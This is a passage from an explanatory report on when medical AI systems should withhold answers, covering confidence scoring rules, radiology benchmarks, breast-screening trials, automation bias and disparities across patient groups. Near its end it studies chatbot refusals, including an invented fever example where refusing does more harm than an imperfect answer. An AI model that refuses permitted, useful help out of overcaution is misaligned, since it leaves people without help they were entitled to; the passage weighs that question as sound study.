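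This shows that accuracy tests reward guessing, but not that they caused the behaviour in the Stanford study or in *CLEAR*. Guo and colleagues instead suspect the part of training in which developers adjust a model towards the replies that human raters prefer. If raters like helpful answers, the model will learn to provide them even when the evidence is incomplete. Both explanations could be true, and Guo and colleagues did not test theirs. A developer could distinguish their effects by training copies of one model with different penalties and different raters, then counting how often each copy abstained.

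Some tests ask for a degree of confidence as well as an answer, and their scoring can go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, gains $q$ points if it is right and loses $q$ if it is wrong. Its average score is

$$pq-(1-p)q=q(2p-1) .$$

When $p$ is above one half, the expected score grows with $q$, so the best policy is to claim full confidence whether the true chance is 51% or 99%. When $p$ is below one half, it is best to claim no confidence. A model that learned to maximise this score would never report moderate confidence, so users could not use its stated confidence to tell a fairly safe answer from a very safe one.

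A small change to the scores for intermediate confidence fixes this. If a right answer earns $2q-q^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$, the average score is $2pq-q^2$, which is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance of being right, $p$. The two rules still agree at both ends of the scale: full confidence earns 1 point if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and zero confidence earns nothing. The table multiplies the scores under both rules by 10 and applies them to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

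| Stated confidence | Linear rule: right / wrong | Average | Quadratic rule: right / wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 25% | +2.5 / −2.5 | 0.5 | +4.4 / −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | +5 / −5 | 1.0 | +7.5 / −2.5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | +7.5 / −7.5 | 1.5 | +9.4 / −5.6 | 3.4 |
| 100% | +10 / −10 | 2.0 | +10 / −10 | 2.0 |

Under the linear rule, claiming certainty scores best. Under the quadratic rule, the best of these five levels is 50%, with 75% close behind, as it should be when the true chance is 60%. But the quadratic rule never makes abstaining the best choice, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns a little if the model states 10%. A hospital would have to decide separately how much confidence is enough to act on.

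### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has built a radiology test that penalises confident errors. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) compared leading models with human experts on the first version. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model diagnosed about 30% of the cases correctly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists.

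The second version, which appeared in July 2026, has 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports how 16 models and a panel of radiologists scored. Each answer came with a confidence from 0 to 4, and a model could also reply "I don't know" for 0 points. A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

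The maximum score is 2,000 points for 200 cases, so a right answer at full confidence earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. A model therefore gains by answering with full confidence instead of abstaining whenever its chance of being right is above one half. It could gain even more by stating moderate confidence, depending on the points for the middle levels. The linear and quadratic rules both fit The Decoder's description, so the description alone doesn't show whether RadLE 2.0 rewards exaggerated confidence.

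A threshold of 50% is low for a diagnosis. The Decoder defends the scoring by arguing that a confident misdiagnosis is far more dangerous than admitting uncertainty. If so, the penalty for a wrong answer should be larger than the reward for a right one. With a penalty of 90 points instead of 10, a model would have to be at least 90% sure before a fully confident answer was worth giving, and the ranking might be quite different.

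The total also combines the ability to answer correctly with the ability to recognize when to withhold an answer. A reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 150 right would score 1,000 despite making 50 confident errors. A reader who got 100 right and replied "I don't know" to the rest would also score 1,000, with no errors. A hospital would want to see coverage and selective risk for each model as well as the total.

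No model led on every measure. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it can handle alone, and whether it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. The best models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists. A hospital that wants to assist radiologists who read every scan might reasonably choose a different model from a hospital that wants to automate the easy scans.

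Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. The CRASH Lab's team says several models would have scored much better by abstaining more. An answer given with full confidence but only a 30% chance of being right loses 4 points on average, so a model could raise its total by withholding such answers, even if it got no better at radiology.

Developers can change how often a model declines to answer from one version to the next, in either direction. The Decoder reports that Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false statements fell by nearly half because Meta's model declines to answer more often. Grok 4.5 makes more false statements than its predecessor because, although it has more knowledge, it is also more confident in its wrong answers. A hospital that tested the earlier Grok and then accepted the update might have seen accuracy improve and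 missed the extra confident errors, unless it also counted how often the new version abstained on the same cases.

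## Whether passing uncertain cases to clinicians improves care

Many tests of deferral, including CoDoC's, used decisions that clinicians had already made without the system, so they can't show how clinicians behave when a system passes them a difficult case. Better evidence now comes from breast screening, where radiologists have worked with systems that label the clear cases and leave the rest to them.

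### Two thresholds for a mammogram

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed an arrangement called decision referral. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and developers set two thresholds. The system classifies scans below the lower threshold as normal and scans above the upper one as suspicious. If the radiologist has judged a scan normal but the system classifies it as suspicious, a warning called the safety net appears. The system abstains on scans between the thresholds, and the radiologist reads them in the usual way.

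Leibig and colleagues simulated this with past mammograms from the German screening programme. The table shows results from two screening centres that had supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared | Scans the system correctly tagged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
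| The system alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set for fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

On its own, the system was worse than a radiologist at both finding cancer and clearing healthy women. In the main setting, the two together did better than either alone, because the system decided only the cases where it was most accurate.

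The simulation counted only cancers that screening had found, so it excluded any that the system spotted but both original readers had missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, right or wrong. Vara, which developed the system, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

### What 119 radiologists did with it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of a later version of Vara's system in routine use. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

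The system tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal, marked 1.5% for the safety net, and left the other 42% unlabelled. Radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged normal. They saw a safety-net warning only if they had already judged a marked scan unsuspicious.

Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the software that displayed these labels. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it (260,739 women) and in the control group if neither did (201,079). Some radiologists saw the normal tags in their list of scans, read those scans in the AI software, and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom and made consensus conferences easier. This unplanned pattern left the control group with more suspicious scans.

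Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the system had tagged them as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

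After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Women were recalled 2.5% less often, a difference that chance could explain. Among recalled women, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group and 14.9% in the control group.

The adjustment reversed the result for recall. Reading the normal-tagged scans in the AI software should have made that group's raw recall rate too low, yet it was higher than the control group's, most likely because the teams who recalled the most women also used the AI software most. The conclusion about recall therefore depends heavily on the correction for differences between radiologists. Other statistical methods gave similar answers. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference in detection of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias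 may remain. Because scans weren't randomly assigned, unrecorded reasons for choosing one software over the other could also have biased the results, and the correction can't account for them. For example, a radiologist might have opened a scan, thought it looked worrying, and moved to the familiar software.

Some of the extra cancers may also have needed no treatment. Of the additional 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000, and its confidence interval included zero.

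PRAIM is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole but weaker evidence for abstention. Radiologists in the AI group saw the safety-net warning on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught a few. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from confident warnings. Abstention may have helped by keeping the system's weaker guesses away from the radiologists, but nobody tested a version that labelled every scan.

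### From fewer readers to none

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI, which did not decide any cases, used a risk score to send each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

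The most useful outcome is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, because it would be higher if a programme missed dangerous tumours. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading* reports sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity of 98.5% in both groups. So a hospital can probably give low-risk scans less human attention without harming patients, if one radiologist still reads them.

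The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which included 31,301 women, went further and tested a strategy in which nobody would read the low-risk scans. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, explains that the researchers assessed every examination under both this strategy and ordinary double reading. Double reading therefore covered the low-risk scans too, and could reveal cancers that the AI strategy would have missed.

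The abstract, reproduced by Cancer.fr, reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it raised the recall rate by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that recall was no worse than with double reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, notes that the proportion of recalled women who had cancer did not fall. More healthy women would still have had to return for tests. Detection and recall both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which takes images of the breast in thin layers.

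PRAIM's data had suggested the opposite effect on recall. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with normal-tagged scans and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recall 15.0% lower. The two studies used different software in different countries. In Córdoba, radiologists also had AI support for the scans they did read, while PRAIM's warnings appeared only after a radiologist had reached a decision. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, so a screening programme shouldn't rely on another programme's result to predict its own recall rate.

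PRAIM also gives an error rate for the normal tags. Across both groups, the system tagged 262,055 scans as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, about one in 5,800. That rate is low partly because cancer is rare in screening. The 45 were 1.6% of all the cancers the programme detected. The count excludes cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed, which only follow-up can reveal.

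The combined evidence that AI reduces workload is stronger than the evidence that it improves detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found almost the same detection rate with AI as with ordinary double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Arrangements that sorted scans by risk or used decision referral cut radiologists' initial readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by 11% on average. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The later AITIC results weaken that conclusion slightly, though the recall rate might make programmes hesitate.

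### Telling people that the system deferred

Hospitals also have to decide what the clinician sees when the model abstains on a case. Kompa and colleagues suggested still showing the model's reading and using the abstention to alert a human to look again. An experiment outside medicine suggests this could backfire.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80. Each person saw 20 photographs with a message saying that the system had deferred, 20 with its prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

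People were right 61.9% of the time when they knew only that the system had deferred, and 58.4% when they knew nothing about it. Across all conditions, revealing the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing the system's prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. People followed the prediction most when they were unsure, and they tended to be unsure about the same photographs as the system.

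The harm from showing the prediction depends on how often it is wrong. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the system was right on exactly half. Without any mention of deferral, seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7. If the system is right on a share $p$ of the deferred cases, showing its prediction helps when

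$$5.1\,p > 8.7\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.63 .$$

In the 1,000-scan example, the system had read 140 of the 200 withheld scans correctly, or 70%. If radiologists reacted as these volunteers did, showing them the withheld readings would raise their accuracy by about one point. If the system had been right on only half of the withheld scans, as in the experiment, showing the readings would lower their accuracy by about two points. A hospital could therefore use the error rate among withheld answers to decide whether to display them, although the effects on its own radiologists might be quite different. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would apply to other tasks or to experts. They gave the same test to two specialists who worked with these photographs, and knowing about the deferral helped both.

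They suggest that the message helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not test this. If they are right, the benefit might fade in a hospital, because a radiologist who receives only deferred scans would see the message on every one. The volunteers saw it on half of the photographs, so it set those apart from the rest.

### Percentages, words and reasons

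Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals about a tool that recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. All but one agreed at least slightly that they wanted to know the uncertainty behind a recommendation, and 10 agreed strongly. More of them felt strongly about this than about any other question in the study. But the tool didn't display its uncertainty, so the study can't show whether that information would have improved their decisions.

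People who want a number may not use it well. Bondi and colleagues cite work by Bhatt and colleagues that found people may interpret uncertainty estimates unreliably. They suggest that a simple category, such as "deferred", could be easier for people without training in statistics. Neither Bondi's experiment nor Wysocki's compared a percentage with a phrase. A hospital choosing between "72%" and "probably" could show its staff the same cases in both forms and count the errors. It would have to repeat the test with patients if they would also see the message.

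AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from a language model. When the model gave a better rationale, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71).

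Suppose a reader accepts 30% of wrong suggestions. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 42%. If the reader also rejects 30% of correct suggestions, a ratio of 0.79 would lower that to 25%. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is right. One set-up in the study was right 76% of the time and the other only 27%, so a persuasive rationale from the second would usually have supported the wrong diagnosis.

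In one case, the model misdiagnosed a tumour of the lining around the lung as synovial sarcoma, a different cancer. Its explanation was well argued, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of the five readers started with the wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one, a fungal infection called mucormycosis, after reading the model's explanation.

Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Decisions also tended to be better when the model was more confident, which suggests that its confidence was informative. However, the accurate set-up used GPT-5 with radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the inaccurate one used GPT-4o with the images themselves. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the change of model could account for some of that. With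 only 10 readers, the figures for expertise are also uncertain.

The results complicate the idea that a system that expresses uncertainty should also explain its answers. An explanation that helps doctors act on a correct warning can also make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Less experienced doctors, who might need the explanation most, seem to be the most likely to be misled.

### Automation bias on accepted answers

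Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Abstention could worsen this bias if clinicians assume that every answer the system does give is safe.

Researchers have measured automation bias in experiments. Bondi and colleagues describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed less accurately after receiving incorrect predictions. The Pakistani trial with planted errors had a similar result. Wysocki and colleagues found that explanations reduced automation bias, but that some participants relied on the model more because its explanation confirmed what they already thought.

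These experiments included far more AI errors than a hospital would accept from a system in use, so they show that the bias exists but not how much harm it does in practice. PRAIM allows a rough check for the bias in routine work. If the normal tag made radiologists careless, they should have found fewer cancers among normal-tagged scans with the AI software than without it.

| Scans that the system tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
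|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Automation bias could explain the gap, but they sent normal-tagged scans to a consensus conference as often as the control group did, which suggests that they did not simply accept the tag. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so chance or selection could also explain the gap. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss all 16 cancers, the 204 found through the safety net would far outweigh them.

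PRAIM may also understate the danger. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software, and the other read the same scan without it. A hospital with a single reader for each scan would not have that protection.

### A reading list of hard cases

Removing the easy scans leaves radiologists with scans that are more likely to show cancer and take longer to read. Across PRAIM, radiologists found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Without the scans tagged normal, the rate would have been 14.2 per 1,000. A radiologist who knows this might look more carefully, or might recall women too readily. In the AI group, scans tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, and the others took 67 seconds. Leaving out the 59% of scans tagged normal would therefore have saved only about 46% of the reading time, and the radiologist would have had fewer quick scans between the slow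 ones.

Whether reading only difficult scans makes radiologists less accurate is still mostly speculation. The higher recall rate in Córdoba is consistent with radiologists becoming more suspicious, but they also had AI support, and the trial didn't separate the two effects. A direct test would give the same radiologists the same difficult scans twice, once without easy scans and once mixed with them.

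A simpler problem, with firmer evidence, is that clinicians may be no better than the system at the cases that are hard for it. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, used an algorithm to divide 20 overnight recordings into stages of sleep. The algorithm flagged the stretches where it was uncertain, and clinicians scored only those, without seeing its answer. The researchers then compared the results with a full expert scoring of each night, on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

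| How the uncertain stretches were settled | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's own answer | 0.55 |
| Clinicians reviewed all of them | 0.54 |
| Clinicians reviewed only those where the distinction mattered clinically | 0.64 |
| Every uncertain stretch replaced with the correct answer | 0.83 |

These averages come from the published results for each recording. Review by clinicians improved 11 recordings, made 7 worse and left 2 unchanged. In the worst case, agreement fell from 0.55 to 0.15. The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 0.28 for its method, but that matches the last row of the table, which assumes that the reviewer is always right. When real reviewers checked every uncertain stretch, there was no improvement on average.

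The algorithm flagged sensible cases, since answering them correctly would have raised agreement a great deal. Reviewing them didn't help because many of the uncertain stretches lay between wakefulness and the lightest stage of sleep, where experts also disagree. Restricting the review to more important distinctions did help, but the researchers introduced that restriction only after the full review had failed.

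### Too many warnings

Clinicians who see constant alerts may start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. PRAIM kept warnings rare, showing radiologists in the AI group the safety net on 0.9% of scans, or about one in 117. They accepted 48% of the warnings, and 9% led to a diagnosis of cancer. The radiologists were still paying attention, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a label.

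The radiologists also rejected 1,156 warnings. Some rejections would have spared healthy women a recall, and others may have left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

A developer might want more warnings because they could help detect more cancers. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, making the safety net more sensitive while leaving the lower threshold unchanged raised the share of cancers detected from 88.4% to 92.1%, but added about 29 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every warning, whereas in PRAIM they accepted about half. PRAIM's target warning rate stayed the same throughout, so its results can't show how acceptance would change if warnings became more common.

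These studies have not measured alert fatigue from safety-net warnings, but it is a reasonable fear, and a modest amount would cancel the benefit. Suppose Vara tripled the number of warnings and the extra ones pointed to 50 more cancers, for a total of 254. If radiologists became a fifth less likely to act on a correct warning, they would find 203 of them, one fewer than before.

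## Who bears the cost of withheld answers

Screening programmes judge deferral by totals, such as the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. A good total can hide harm to a small group of patients. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 scans in the earlier example come from group A and 100 come from group B, whose patients were rare in the training data.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
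| Scans | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong if the system answers everything | 60 (6.7%) | 20 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| Withheld cases | 150 (17%) | 50 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct readings among the withheld | 102 | 38 | 140 |
| Accepted answers | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong among accepted | 12 (1.6%) | 8 (16%) | 20 (2.5%) |

Overall selective risk is still 2.5%, but it is 1.6% in group A and 16% in group B. Abstention lowers group B's error rate slightly, from 20% to 16%, but that rate goes from 3 times group A's to 10 times. The system also now withholds answers on half of group B's scans, and a doctor who knows only the 2.5% figure will trust its answers on the other half far too much.

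### Why abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in all five of the datasets they tested. They explain it with the margin, which equals the system's confidence when an answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. A confident mistake has a large negative margin, and a case on which the system is undecided has a margin near zero. With a threshold $\tau$, the system abstains when the margin is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most $m$, the accuracy of its accepted answers is

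$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)} .$$

Here $F(-\tau)$ is the share of confident mistakes and $1-F(\tau)$ is the share of confident right answers.

If a group's margins follow a bell curve, a stricter threshold steadily raises accuracy when the system is right about the group more than half the time, and steadily lowers it when the system is right less than half the time. (The proof covers any symmetric distribution in which the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the average.) A classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs showed the second pattern. It was usually wrong about the group it handled worst, and more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

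The system in the 1,000-scan example is right about 80% of group B, so abstention can help the group and still leave it further behind. Jones and colleagues compare each system with a reference that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but selects them without regard to group. In the example, the reference would have a selective risk of 2.1% in group A and 6.9% in group B, less than half of the actual 16%. They prove that group B can match the reference at every threshold only if

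$$\frac{f_B(0)}{f_A(0)}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{error rate in B}}{\text{error rate in A}} ,$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of margins at zero, or roughly how common it is for the system to be completely undecided. Such scans would have to be at least three times as common in group B as in group A. In their simulations, the condition rarely held.

The relative gap in error rates can widen even if the system's confidence behaves the same way for both groups. Suppose both groups' margins follow bell curves of equal width, but group B's average is lower because its scans are harder. With the error rates above, a threshold one standard deviation from zero would reduce errors from 6.7% to 0.9% in group A and from 20% to 7.0% in group B. The ratio would rise from 3 to about 8, because the tail of confident mistakes shrinks faster when the curve's centre is further from zero.

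Jones and colleagues saw nearly this arrangement in chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often drain through a tube. In 90% of the training images, fluid and a tube or other support device were either both present or both absent, so the model could learn to look for the device, as with the chest drains described earlier. Its accuracy was lowest for patients with fluid but no device, who made up 5% of the training images. As the model abstained more, its average accuracy improved, but its accuracy for these patients rose slightly and then fell, and was well below the reference at every threshold.

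These patients most need the diagnosis, because they may not have received treatment yet. The researchers selected the training images to strengthen the link between fluid and devices, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary hospital data.

### Rare conditions

Abstention may also disadvantage patients with particular diseases. Lechuga López and colleagues, whose MedFuse model predicts 25 conditions in intensive care, found that abstention often failed to help with the rarer ones. Across all patients, MedFuse's calibration error was lowest for "other upper respiratory disease", at 0.7%, but among patients who had such a disease it was 92%, the highest for any condition.

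Part of that contrast arises because the disease is rare, as explained earlier, but it still matters for abstention. A model that gives nearly everyone a low risk classifies nearly everyone as healthy with high confidence. Many patients with the disease therefore receive a wrong answer that passes the threshold, while the system withholds answers for patients whose estimated risk is just high enough to make the prediction uncertain.

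Across the 25 conditions, abstention did worse where calibration was worse among patients with the condition. The same was true of two other models that combined health records with X-rays. For three conditions with fairly low calibration errors in both sick and healthy patients, abstention gave stable, improving results. Lechuga López and colleagues suspect the main cause is the shortage of positive cases in training, but their experiments do not establish this.

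Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised MedFuse's AUROC, averaged over the range of thresholds, from 0.705 to 0.764, but it also raised the model's overall calibration error from 2.1% to 4.9%. A hospital that compared the two versions by overall calibration would have chosen the one that was worse at abstaining. The gains for individual conditions were mostly small and rarely statistically significant, so reweighting is only a partial remedy.

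### Separate thresholds and separate guarantees

Because abstention tends to magnify existing gaps between groups, developers can try to close them in training. Jones and colleagues trained new models to minimise the error in whichever group had the highest error. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the reference, although a small gap remained for chest X-rays. This method requires a group label for every training patient. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proposes another method for models that predict a number. On insurance data, it kept the minority group's error roughly flat as coverage fell, whereas the error rose with an ordinary method.

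A hospital that can't retrain a model could set a separate threshold for each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The study compared race groups at two hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray models. No model was significantly better at ranking images for one group than for another. But at a shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, they differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6. Separate thresholds might therefore remove some of these differences. The study did not test this, and its thresholds determined whether a finding was classed as positive or negative, not whether an answer was withheld.

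In the 1,000-scan example, the system is wrong on 24% of the group B scans it withholds and 16% of those it accepts, so its confidence barely distinguishes right readings from wrong ones. If the hospital loosened the threshold until the system answered 83 of group B's scans, matching group A's coverage, the system would make about eight more errors, and its error rate on accepted scans would rise to about 19%. Equal coverage therefore doesn't make the system equally safe for both groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) makes the same point, and proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group.

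If the hospital instead withheld the system's answers on every scan from group B, overall selective risk would fall from 2.5% to 1.6%. That would look like an improvement, even though no one in the group would get an answer.

Separate thresholds also don't help when the diagnosis determines who is in the group. A hospital can see which patients have a chest drain, but it can't apply a special threshold to patients with undiagnosed fluid because it doesn't yet know who they are.

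Guarantees for each group require many more labels. With 12 errors in 750 answers, the hospital can be 95% confident that group A's error rate is below about 2.6%. With 8 errors in 50, it can be 95% confident only that group B's is below about 27%. Certifying a 5% limit for group B at the same confidence would take at least 59 answers, all of them correct. At 50% coverage, that means 118 scans from group B, or about 1,180 from the whole hospital.

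Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, measured this burden for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast gave a range meant to contain all of a patient's future test results, for a chosen share of patients. One method calibrated the ranges on everyone together, and another did so separately for each group. When a group with only $n$ labelled patients is calibrated separately, finite ranges can't guarantee a share above $n/(n+1)$. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 patients, and four patients can support at most 80%.

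| High-risk group | Target | Calibrated on everyone | Calibrated separately | Combined repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 90% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95% | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| High dementia severity score | 90% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| High dementia severity score | 95% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Calibrating each group separately, the most obvious way to protect a small group, made things worse in every row. The repair reused data from other splits to enlarge each group's calibration set, and never made a group's range narrower than the range for everyone. It met or nearly met every target, but its ranges were 1.6 to 2.1 times as wide as a standard range, so these patients still get the guarantee in exchange for forecasts that are less useful to their doctors. The rates are imprecise because they come from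 only 40 to 45 visits per group.

Calibrating on everyone fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups at high clinical risk, but showed no average shortfall in groups defined by sex, age, education or race. A hospital that checked only demographic groups could have missed the largest failures. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, show that substantial differences can remain in finer subgroups despite a guarantee for the group as a whole. A guarantee might hold for women overall but fail among older women, and dividing groups further leaves fewer labels for each. Using hospital records, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that methods for protecting sensitive groups often work by producing much longer lists of possible answers.

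### When nobody takes over

A withheld answer, like a wrong one, can harm a patient. If a withheld scan waits two weeks for a radiologist, abstention adds an average of 7 days for patients in group B and about 2 days for those in group A. Tang and Chen point out that an underconfident model escalates cases it could have handled automatically. Someone must read those scans, so other patients may wait longer.

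The deferral rule described earlier compares the system with the clinician who takes over. A person using a chatbot at home may have no clinician to turn to, so the relevant comparison is with what that person would do alone. Suppose that 1,000 parents ask whether a feverish child needs urgent care, and 50 of the children need it.

| What the chatbot does | Seriously ill children kept at home | Other children taken in unnecessarily |
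|---|---|---|
| Answers, with some mistakes | 5 | 95 |
| Refuses, and parents decide alone | 15 | 200 |
| Tells every parent to seek urgent care | 2 | 900 |

With these invented numbers, refusing is worse than giving the imperfect answer in both columns. Sending everyone to hospital protects three more children than answering does, but it causes 805 more unnecessary visits, or about 270 for each additional child protected. That might be acceptable in a city with a quiet children's clinic, but not where the nearest hospital is hours away or the parents can't afford the visit.

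Critics reply that false reassurance is worse than a refusal, because a refusal does not calm a worried parent. The parents of the five children kept at home in the first row might have sought care if the chatbot had not answered. In that case, the chatbot would have harmed those five children while helping the 15 whose parents would have kept them at home without its advice. Someone who considers causing a harm more than three times as bad as failing to prevent one could still prefer the refusal.

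A refusal can itself also do harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, warns about responses that worsen distress or make it harder for a person to get care. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts may feel rejected by a refusal.

In *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), the psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca defends refusals as a safety mechanism. He wants evaluators to ask whether the tool identified the missing information and directed the person somewhere safe. This is a better test than counting refusals because it distinguishes a chatbot that says only that it can't give medical advice from one that gives a parent something to do next, such as providing the child's weight or calling a nurse helpline.

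### How often health chatbots refuse

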